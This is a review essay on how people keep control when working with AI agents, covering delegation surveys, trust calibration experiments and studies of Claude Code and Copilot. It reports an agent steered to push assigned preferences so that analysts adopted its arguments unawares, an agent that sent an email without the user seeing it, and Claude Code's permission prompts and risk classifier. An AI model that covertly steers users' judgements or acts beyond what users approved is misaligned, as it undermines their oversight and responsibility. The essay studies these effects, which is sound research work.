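Researchers usually measure over-reliance by checking whether people accept wrong advice. This requires decisions with a right answer, and the trial deliberately used decisions without one. A participant who followed the agent every time could still have submitted a respectable analysis.

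Anyone who learns from advice chooses things they would not have chosen alone, so an alternative definition that counts such choices as over-reliance on an agent is too broad. It also treats the unaided choice as correct, even if the analyst had no opinion and would have picked a method out of habit.

A better test is whether the person considered both options before choosing. The test works even when there is no right answer, and researchers can partly check it in the conversation record. By this standard, the 39% of decisions on which people took no position and asked about no alternatives are the clearest cause for concern, even if every choice was defensible.

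Working alone would not obviously have been better either. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. The agent seems to have improved the parts of the work that a reviewer could check, while its assigned preferences determined most of the parts that depended on judgement. A reviewer looking for errors would find few, and would have no reason to ask why the analyst had measured yield per hectare.

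The trial's design limits how far its results apply to ordinary use. It used one task with synthetic data, and the participants were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' professional experience in analysis. The recommendation would not affect any real farms, so participants may have deferred more readily than they would at work. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

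The researchers had also told the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent might push less hard. But ordinary agents are not neutral either, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it was not told which side to take. If many teams use the same model, their analyses could agree because of the model's bias, and readers might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

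Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the three authors worked for the company while the third was in its fellowship programme. The main finding does little to promote Claude Code, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it. The comparison of speed and errors is more favourable to the product, so it would be especially useful for outside researchers to repeat that part.

### Whose work is it?

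After the task, a small majority of participants (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Owning a recommendation is not quite the same as feeling in control, however, since someone can take responsibility for a report while admitting that others shaped it. Participants who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as the other participants.

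When participants had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick's headline, the experts followed it without noticing. This goes further than the evidence, because participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Someone asked to justify measuring yield per hectare would normally talk about farming, even if they knew the agent had suggested it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, draws the safer conclusion that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

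In two studies with 30 and 96 people, Fiona Draxler and colleagues (2024) found that users did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, yet refrained from publicly naming the AI as the author, which the researchers called the "AI ghostwriter effect". People felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel similarly found that people who wrote longer prompts for a short story felt more ownership of the result.

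In these studies, people's sense of ownership seems to reflect how much they contributed. The analysts had put in about an hour of work, so it isn't surprising that many thought of the recommendation as theirs. Didion and colleagues' participants likewise took credit for an outcome when they had given a specific command. But effort and approval are weak evidence of where an idea came from. An analyst can work hard on a report, approve every step and sincerely call it her own, even though coin flips decided most of its judgement calls.

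### Is the feeling worth designing for?

Results like Dietvorst's are part of the case for designing systems that let users feel in control. When a model forecasts better than people do, but people will use it only if they can adjust it, allowing adjustments can improve their forecasts even if the adjustments make the model slightly less accurate. In one of his experiments, limited adjustments led to better long-term performance than unlimited ones.

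A sense of control may also keep people motivated. In laboratory experiments, people persisted longer at a task with diminishing rewards when researchers had inflated their sense of control. This could be useful in rehabilitation or training, where people often give up too early. But the same thing happened in a rigged contest where persisting cost them money, so whether motivation based on a false belief helps people depends on the task.

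Some deception might also serve users' goals. Hsu and colleagues imagine a person with an eating disorder who keeps asking a social network for more dieting videos. The network might pretend to comply, on the grounds that the user would endorse this on reflection. The researchers still consider placebo settings for social media rarely ethical. A company that makes such exceptions has to decide what its users would endorse, and it may profit from what it decides.

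The main objection is that people who feel in control accept responsibility and risks that they otherwise might not. Vaccaro's participants blamed themselves for the behaviour of a random slider. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people shared more personal information when they had more detailed controls over sharing it. If such controls don't protect people as they expect, feeling in control can leave them worse off than having no controls.

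Responsibility is particularly important in expert work. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible when an agent's work causes harm. In the Anthropic trial, each recommendation had a named human analyst, which suggests a different problem. Organisations treat an expert's signature as evidence of independent judgement, but it is weaker evidence if the expert mostly adopted the agent's preferences.

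An interface can give people a useful feeling of control without misleading them. Dietvorst's participants knew exactly how little they could change, and that small amount of control was enough for most of them to use the better forecasts. This is a good reason to offer small, real controls and state their limits plainly. It does little to justify controls that have no effect, and Hsu's results suggest that these may not satisfy people much anyway.

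Making controls real would not have helped the analysts, who could already overrule the agent at any time. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could instead ask for the user's view first, or give the best argument for each option. Either approach might make people feel less in control, because they would face decisions the agent used to make for them.

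## Which tasks do people hand to an agent, and which do they keep?

In Anthropic's trial, the researchers assigned the analysts a task and gave them an agent. Outside a trial, people decide what to delegate, and they can keep control of a task by doing it themselves. Researchers first studied this choice by asking people what they would delegate. More recently, they have given people a working agent and recorded what they did.

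### Early answers about imaginary AI

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four grounds on which people decide:

- motivation (whether they enjoy the task, value it or want to master it);
- difficulty (how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes);
- risk (how likely and how serious a failure is, and whether someone must answer for it);
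- trust (whether they think the AI is able, can explain itself and will protect their interests).

One survey covered 100 tasks and collected about 1,000 responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated one task and chose among no AI, a human lead with AI help, an AI lead with human help, and full automation. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it.

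People most often wanted a human to lead with help from AI, and no task's average response amounted to a preference for full automation. The second result is not very surprising, because most tasks had five responses. For the average to count as a preference for full automation, at least three people had to choose it and the others had to give nearly the same answer. People seldom agreed that closely. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the tasks they disagreed about most.

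Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability (0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. After Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests, no measure of risk correlated significantly with willingness to delegate. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), respondents gave scheduling an important business meeting an average of 3.0 and reading bedtime stories to their child an average of 1.8, although they considered the meeting riskier. Parents presumably want to read to their children themselves.

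These answers are now mainly of historical interest because respondents in 2019 had to imagine an AI that could do most of these tasks. People who doubt that a machine can do a job have little reason to delegate it, so the link with trust may reflect the technology of the time as much as any lasting wish to stay in control.

### What people said in 2026

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, partly avoided this problem by asking people how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each rated nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

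Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages and mental health (1.51) the lowest, with workplace tasks at 1.96. People wanted to delegate the entire task in 15% of their answers and none of it in 16%. Trust was again the strongest predictor of how much they wanted to delegate. People also wanted to delegate less when they feared automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference after the researchers adjusted for people's other answers.

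Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an AI agent. On nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

Many of Wheeler's respondents described an arrangement between doing a task themselves and handing it over completely. In two-thirds of the usable comments, respondents asked for help or collaboration. In nearly half, they asked the AI to do the task, and in a quarter they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues call the preferred arrangement "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

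However, only 8.8% of the comments explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Some people may have taken that right for granted. Others may not have thought about approval because no agent had yet acted in their name without asking.

### Five tasks with a real agent

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students all did the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

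| Task | Intended stakes | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

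Students trusted the agent least with the email, and wanted it to ask first much more than on any other task. The email could not be taken back once sent and another person would read it, though it was not the task with the highest stakes. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that these two properties matter more than stakes alone. Horvitz's rule also sets a high threshold for acting when a mistake is hard to undo.

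The comparison with the assignment is not quite fair, though. A student could lose marks by submitting the wrong file, but OpenClaw only named the right file and checked that nothing was missing, so the student could look at the answer before acting on it. The study therefore shows that people don't ask for approval just because a subject is important, but it can't show how they would react to an agent that submitted the assignment itself. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways, and propose varying reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes constant.

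The students also thought the agent had done the email less well than the other tasks. This could explain some of their lower trust, since a student who disliked the wording would have had another reason to want to see the email first. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because most students considered the email adequate or good, and all 20 named the missing confirmation as a risk.

### Regretting a task that went well

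Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, meaning dissatisfaction that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if the result was good. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. The student explained, "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

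This case complicates the definition because the student had authorised the agent to send an email but had not approved that particular email. People who ask a colleague to write to someone for them may likewise expect to see the draft, without thinking to say so. An agent that follows the instruction literally can break this unstated condition even if it writes a good message.

A milder case came from the schedule task, where OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file as well as displaying it. Eight students were surprised to find the file, and one complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. Creating a file is easy to undo, so asking permission might have annoyed the students more than the file did. Telling them about it would probably have been enough.

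The evidence for regret is indirect. The researchers inferred it from comments in which students praised the result but objected to the action, and no rating question covered it. They had also asked students for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites criticism. A student who says that sending an email unchecked is risky may not regret that the agent sent it. Still, the idea identifies a problem that greater accuracy won't solve, because even if the agent wrote a better email, the user wouldn't see it before the recipient did.

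### Sixteen tasks in a practice system

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did when they could either use an agent or do the work by hand. Their 73 participants, also undergraduates, used a content management system, a program for running a website, to create, read, update and delete posts, user accounts and similar records. One group of 23 had only the ordinary menus and forms. A second group of 25 also had a chat assistant that could do the same operations, and a third group of 25 had the assistant and instructions to rely on it as much as possible.

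| Average per task | By hand only | Free choice | Told to rely on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Pages opened | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |
| Time | 48.2 s | 51.9 s | 46.6 s |

The assistant saved clicks but no measurable time. The timings included writing the request, waiting for the reply and checking the changes, so these steps may have offset the time saved on clicking.

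Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for updating and deleting than for reading and creating, because they considered operations that can destroy data riskier. But participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, about the same as for reading (0.39) and more than for updating (0.25). The differences between the four operations were not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

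People differed from one another much more consistently. Differences between participants accounted for about half the variance in the number of messages. Some used the assistant for many of the 16 tasks and others hardly touched it, even in the group told to rely on it. Dizon and colleagues suggest that people may already have a stable tendency to trust machines, but they did not measure trust. Participants might equally have formed a habit during the first few tasks. Someone who got a good answer early on might have kept asking, while someone who quickly found the right menu might have carried on by hand.

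### Why the studies seem to disagree

Students in one study strongly objected when an agent took an irreversible action without asking, while those in the other were no less willing to use an agent for deletions. These results can be reconciled because the researchers measured different things. OpenClaw's users had to delegate every task and said whether they wanted the agent to check with them. Dizon's participants chose whether to use the assistant, but nobody asked them whether they wanted it to check. A person could be willing to have an assistant delete a post and still want to confirm the deletion first.

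People can also say they want to approve an action without having to do the work of approving it. The OpenClaw students answered after a single email, and might have felt differently after approving 40. Comfort can also grow with use. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people's comfort with letting an AI plan for them rose from about 5 to 6.5 out of 7 during a deployment. But actions don't reveal preferences perfectly either. People may ask an assistant to delete something because they can't find the right button, not because they trust it with deletions.

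Neither study had real consequences, but the email's consequences were easier to imagine. Most students can picture a professor reading a clumsy message with their name on it, while losing a practice post would matter to no one. Pochampally and colleagues argue that students would object even more strongly if their real accounts were involved, which seems likely for the email. Dizon's participants might also have been more careful with records that mattered to them.

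The amount left to the agent's judgement may be just as important. The researchers had told Dizon's participants what to delete, so the assistant could go wrong mainly by picking the wrong record. After a successful operation, the system usually opened the relevant page to show them the result. The OpenClaw students let the agent word a whole email. If this explanation is right, people should care less about approving an email whose text they have dictated, even though they can't unsend it either. Neither group of researchers tested this.

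Both sets of measurements are also crude. Pochampally and colleagues measured the wish to be asked with a single question written for their study, which can't separate a desire for control from annoyance with what had just happened. A count of messages is also a poor measure of caution, because careful users might send more messages about a deletion, for example to confirm which record the assistant had found. Dizon and colleagues therefore call their result on risk inconclusive. There were only three deletion tasks, and both studies used a fixed order, so people may have reacted partly to what came before.

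The studies also suggest that delegation depends on both the task and the person. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people trust an agent differently for each task, but their figures show large individual differences too. When the students ranked the tasks by trust, their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They agreed more about when the agent should ask (0.44). Lubars and Tan's respondents had also disagreed widely. A company could reasonably make its agent ask before sending an email, but it would find it harder to choose one set of tasks that everybody wants to delegate.

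### Who starts the delegation

In all of these studies, either the user or the researchers decided when to give the agent a task, but software can also start the delegation. *Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the system. According to Pochampally and colleagues' summary, people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started it themselves. When the system started it, they could show *reactance*, the urge to resist when something seems to limit one's freedom.

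*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) found a related effect among full-time workers in the United States. In the first experiment, 761 people imagined preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague. Help they had not requested made them feel more threatened, meaning that it made them doubt their competence or independence. For ChatGPT, the average threat rating was 2.37 when the help was requested and 2.70 when it was not. For the colleague, the ratings were 1.83 and 2.83. Unrequested help was about as threatening from a colleague as from ChatGPT, but requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT.

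A second experiment, with 571 workers, compared three ways an AI feature in PowerPoint might help. Threat averaged 2.47 when people asked for help, 2.93 when the AI offered it and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when the AI produced a draft without asking. Unrequested help was no less threatening when the AI asked first.

The OpenClaw students, who badly wanted the agent to ask, were in a different situation. They had already chosen the goal, and a question before sending would have let them check how the agent had carried it out, whereas the PowerPoint assistant's question implied that the user needed help. An approval prompt can therefore return a decision to someone who has delegated a task, but it doesn't make an uninvited offer more welcome. Harari and Amir measured reactions to short written scenarios, so their results may not apply to people who have worked with an assistant for months.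 They also measured threat rather than felt control.

People may feel in control of a task they don't start each time if they set the terms. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine household robots. Using a statistical model, they estimated felt control on a five-point scale at 3.4 for a robot the user steered remotely, 2.5 for one the user had taught, and 1.5 for a fully autonomous one programmed by its manufacturer. The taught robot and the fully autonomous one both acted on their own, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of teaching, because users could also take over the robot they had taught, while the fully autonomous one could start chores without a command. Participants wanted to be more involved in riskier tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

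At work, an employer may decide which tasks people can hand to an agent. In *A Human-in-Control Model*, Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026) consider how workers adjust their sense of personal control when their organisation encourages or limits delegation to AI. They argue that limits can also be disruptive, because workers who want to delegate lose something when they can't. An employer that bans agents to keep people in charge may therefore leave some of them feeling less in control of their work.

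## When does a user's trust match what an agent can do?

In the surveys by Lubars and Tan and by Wheeler and colleagues, trust in the AI predicted people's willingness to delegate better than any other factor. Whether people delegate sensibly therefore depends on whether their trust is warranted. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the particular task. Someone with calibrated trust gives an agent the work it does well, and either checks its work on the rest or does the rest themselves.

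### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on trust but also on workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability. A manager who trusts an agent to book a flight might still book it herself because explaining her preferences would take longer. She might also distrust its summary of a contract but use it anyway because the meeting starts in five minutes. Usage logs therefore don't measure how much people trusted a system, so Dizon and colleagues treated their count of messages to an assistant as a sign of reliance, not of trust.

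Lee and See take their terms for inappropriate reliance from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is relying on automation when it can't do the task well, which includes over-relying on an AI agent, and *disuse* is rejecting automation that would have helped. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers.

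According to Lee and See, trust can rest on a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). A user might trust an email assistant because its last 50 drafts were good, because she knows that it checks her calendar before accepting a meeting, or because she believes its makers built it to serve her. A good record is strong evidence about how the assistant will do more of the same work, but little evidence about how it will do a new kind. Knowing how the assistant works may help her more with a new kind of task.

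### One level of trust for two tasks

Suppose an agent finds the right document 95% of the time and books the right travel 60% of the time. Checking a result takes one minute and always reveals a mistake early enough to fix it without losing more time. The user loses ten minutes to each mistake she misses. Checking saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above 10%, so she should check the bookings but not the documents.

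Suppose the user trusts the agent equally on every task, at a level that matches its overall accuracy on the work she gives it. The table shows how many minutes she loses over 200 tasks.

| Mix of tasks | Overall accuracy | Check nothing | Check everything | Check only bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documents, 100 bookings | 77.5% | 450 | 200 | 150 |
| 180 documents, 20 bookings | 91.5% | 170 | 200 | 110 |

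With the first mix, she expects a mistake in more than one task in five, so she checks everything. She spends 100 minutes checking documents to avoid losing 50 minutes to mistakes. With the second mix, she expects a mistake in fewer than one task in ten, so she checks nothing and misses the mistakes in eight of 20 bookings. In both cases she estimates the agent's overall accuracy exactly right, but that estimate is wrong for every task she applies it to.

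In Lee and See's terms, a user's trust lacks *functional specificity* if she trusts the system as a whole and does not distinguish between its functions. They also describe *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Resolution is poor if a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust.

### Plans that look right

Taking part in an agent's work might help people learn when to trust it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation. It first wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out one step at a time, turning each step into a single action such as a payment.

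The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, another could approve, correct or replace each action as it came up, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. These questions measured attitude, and the researchers scored the agent's success separately.

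Three plans were flawed and three were correct. The table covers the 63 people who could not change the plan or the actions. Its trust figures are calculated from the calibration scores that He and colleagues published.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
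| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People were very poor at adjusting their trust to the agent's success rate. Their trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the agent's success ranged from 0% to 98%. On average, they trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. All of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine". In the currency task, the plan put the two required transactions in the same step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it carried out one transaction and missed the other. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a user who forgot it could have read the plan carefully without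 spotting the flaw.

The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, so users could not have foreseen the failure however carefully they read the plan. The researchers' calibration score counted trust in the trip plan as correct, although the trip nearly always failed, and trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although the payment usually succeeded. The average score of 50% is therefore a poor measure of how well people predicted outcomes. The comparison in the table avoids this problem, but its results are hardly better.

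Watching the agent work helped a little, but after the currency exchange, about half of the people in this group still trusted the execution, even though it had failed every time.

User involvement did not significantly change the overall success rate, which was 54% with no involvement, 53% when people could correct only the actions, 47% when they could edit only the plan, and 56% when they could do both. The effect varied by task. Editing the plan raised success on the currency exchange task from zero to between 10% and 13%, and correcting actions raised it on the trip task from 6% to 23%. But people also edited plans that were already correct. The alarm task succeeded about 92% of the time when people could not edit the plan and about 78% when they could.

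Letting users edit the agent's plan or correct its actions did not improve the calibration of their trust, and on the alarm task, editing the plan made it worse. Lack of use doesn't explain this, since 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could correct actions did so. Taking part in both stages also made the work more demanding, and people were less confident in whichever stage they had been involved in.

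He and colleagues write in their abstract that users can easily "mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible, meaning that users wrongly trust them. Dizon and colleagues seem to have taken the word to mean distrust, since they describe the finding as trust diminishing easily.

Current agents would probably do much better on these tasks, so people who trust nearly every plan would be right more often without being any better at recognising a bad one.

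### What people carry over from the last task

People might learn to tell an agent's good work from bad by using it for longer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked this learning in 240 American adults. Each did ten rounds of three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. The researchers had scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time, so the study could measure their reliance on the AI separately from their beliefs about its accuracy.

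Participants carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. When their final estimate of its accuracy on one task was ten points higher, their first estimate on the next was three or four points higher. Other things being equal, someone who finished a task believing the AI was right 80% of the time would start the next one with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished at 40%.

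Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response. That seems too strict, because people were using what looked like one system. How well a system does one task is some evidence of how well it will do another. But that evidence was misleading here, as it could be with a real agent that is excellent at finding documents but poor at booking travel.

People also revised their estimates too slowly within each task, at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 60% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. After one more answer, Bayes' rule moves her estimate a fifth of the way toward the result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). A correct answer should raise it to 68% and a wrong one lower it to 48%. At half the rate, she would end up at 64% or 54%. The researchers worked out how firmly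 people held their beliefs by asking how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so people moved less than their own predictions implied.

These beliefs were the main influence on whether people let the AI answer. The paper's abstract reports that self-confident people relied on the AI less than others with the same beliefs about it, but the introduction reports no such effect.

Participants had unusually good conditions for learning because they saw the right answer after every round. Users of an agent may never find out that a cheaper flight existed or that a summary left something out, so they probably correct their expectations even more slowly.

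### After a mistake

Noticing a mistake can make people trust an agent too little. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify and made people reject algorithms that outperformed them. This seems to conflict with Biswas and colleagues' own finding that people change their minds too slowly, but the two kinds of study may have measured different things. A person can lower her estimate of an agent's accuracy by only a few points and still decide never to use it again.

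Losing trust in one system can make people trust others less. In a study by Richardson and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

Even a rational user regains trust slowly after an agent makes a mistake. If she believes that the agent is right 90% of the time, one mistake lowers her estimate, and it takes nine correct answers in a row to restore it. If she starts at 95%, it takes 19. In general, it takes p/(1 − p) correct answers, where p is her original estimate, no matter how firmly she held it.

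Users who stop delegating to an agent also stop seeing when it is right, so they may keep avoiding it long after it has improved. Someone who gives up on a booking agent, for example, learns nothing about its later bookings, whereas Biswas's participants saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer themselves. Overtrust should be easier to correct, because people who keep using an agent keep getting evidence about it, but only if they can see its mistakes.

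None of these experiments tested ways of repairing trust, such as having the agent explain what went wrong. Dietvorst's forecasters kept more confidence in a model after its mistakes when they could adjust its estimates, so some control may reduce the loss of trust. He et al. expect trust to fall sharply when users discover that a convincing plan was wrong, but they did not test this.

An unauthorised act can reduce trust even when the work is good, as the OpenClaw students' reaction to the email the agent sent unseen suggests. Pochampally and colleagues relate this to Mayer and colleagues' model, in which trust depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. The quality of the email is evidence of the agent's ability, but sending it unseen suggests the agent does not respect limits. Pochampally and colleagues also compare the students' reactions with the surprise of pilots whose cockpit automation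 did something correct but unexpected.

Because of this distinction, showing the user each draft would address the complaint directly, whereas more well-written emails would do little to restore trust if the agent sent them unseen too. The loss of trust did not seem to spread, since ratings recovered on the next task, comparing internship offers, though that task gave the agent no opportunity to send anything. The study measured users' attitudes toward the agent but not how much they relied on it.

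### More automatic approval, more interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, differs with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless users changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They did so in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

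People who approve everything in advance also interrupt more than people who approve each action separately, who can prevent a bad action by refusing permission. Suppose the agent makes one bad choice in 20 steps. A new user rejects it at the prompt, while an experienced user lets the agent run, notices the choice and stops it. Both have corrected the agent once, but only the experienced user's correction counts as an interruption.

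Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Even when a user notices something and interrupts, we can't tell how much else they missed. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate had nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

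The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. It covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users might have approved everything automatically from the start. The rates of automatic approval and interruption are also separate averages, so the people who approve automatically are not necessarily the ones who interrupt.

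*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They objected far more often after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. This share was about the same when the agent had written nearly all the code, so people who leave the coding to an agent do not necessarily stop checking its work.

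The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that it paused for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Developers who publish their logs may not be typical, and a language model was used to classify which of their messages were objections. Both sources recorded people's behaviour, not their own reports of how much they trusted the agent.

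Later figures make approval look like an even less reliable sign of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. These developers accepted plans much less readily than He's participants, perhaps because the plans concerned their own work. Users may also reject a plan only because they want to change a detail.

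Approving 97% of requests may be sensible if nearly all of them are harmless. To test how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. A user who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row also has good reason to expect another, but will miss a dangerous one by trusting every request equally.

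Anthropic used this result to support replacing the requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans, so a session without approval prompts may now mean only that the user never changed the settings.

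## How did programmers' control change as suggestions gave way to agents?

The first users of GitHub Copilot made much smaller decisions than users of Claude Code, who supervise an agent that is already at work. When Copilot's users paused, a suggestion appeared in grey text at the cursor. They could press Tab to accept it and edit it afterwards, or ignore it and keep typing. Researchers studied this form of assistance almost from its release, and later the agents that took over much of the work.

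### Accept, edit or ignore

In an early experiment, reported in *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) asked 24 people, all but one of them university students, to write short Python programs. Each person had 20 minutes to do one task with Copilot and 20 minutes to do another with IntelliSense, an older tool that completes one word or symbol at a time.

Nineteen of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, but it did not clearly improve their performance. Tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Participants failed five tasks with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, which was also not a significant difference. In three of the five Copilot failures, they got stuck trying to repair faulty code it had produced.

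Twelve participants found Copilot's code hard to understand and change, and five felt that they had lost some control over their program. Being able to reject every suggestion was not enough to make them feel in control of code they didn't understand. Some accepted the code anyway, including one who said, "I guess I will take its word."

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot for tasks such as building part of a chat program. They identified two ways of working. In *acceleration*, programmers know what they want to write and use Copilot to write it faster. In *exploration*, they are unsure how to proceed and use Copilot for ideas. Barke and colleagues describe the programmer as driving in acceleration and Copilot as driving in exploration.

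Programmers who were accelerating compared each suggestion with the code they had in mind and could reject a bad one within seconds. Long suggestions interrupted them, and three participants had switched Copilot off before the study partly because it distracted them. When exploring, programmers described what they wanted in a comment, looked through as many as ten suggestions, and often ran the code to check it. Some felt writing these comments gave them more control, but programmers were less able to judge the results when exploring. Some trusted a suggestion because similar code appeared in several others, and some assumed the first must be the best.

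*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) reports that most students in an introductory programming course thought Copilot would help them write code faster, but they also worried about relying on it and not understanding the code it wrote.

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, including LookOut's designer, Eric Horvitz, measured how much work accepting and rejecting suggestions involved. They gave 21 programmers from one large organisation a coding task that took about 12 minutes on average. The programmers then watched a recording of their session and labelled what they were doing at each moment.

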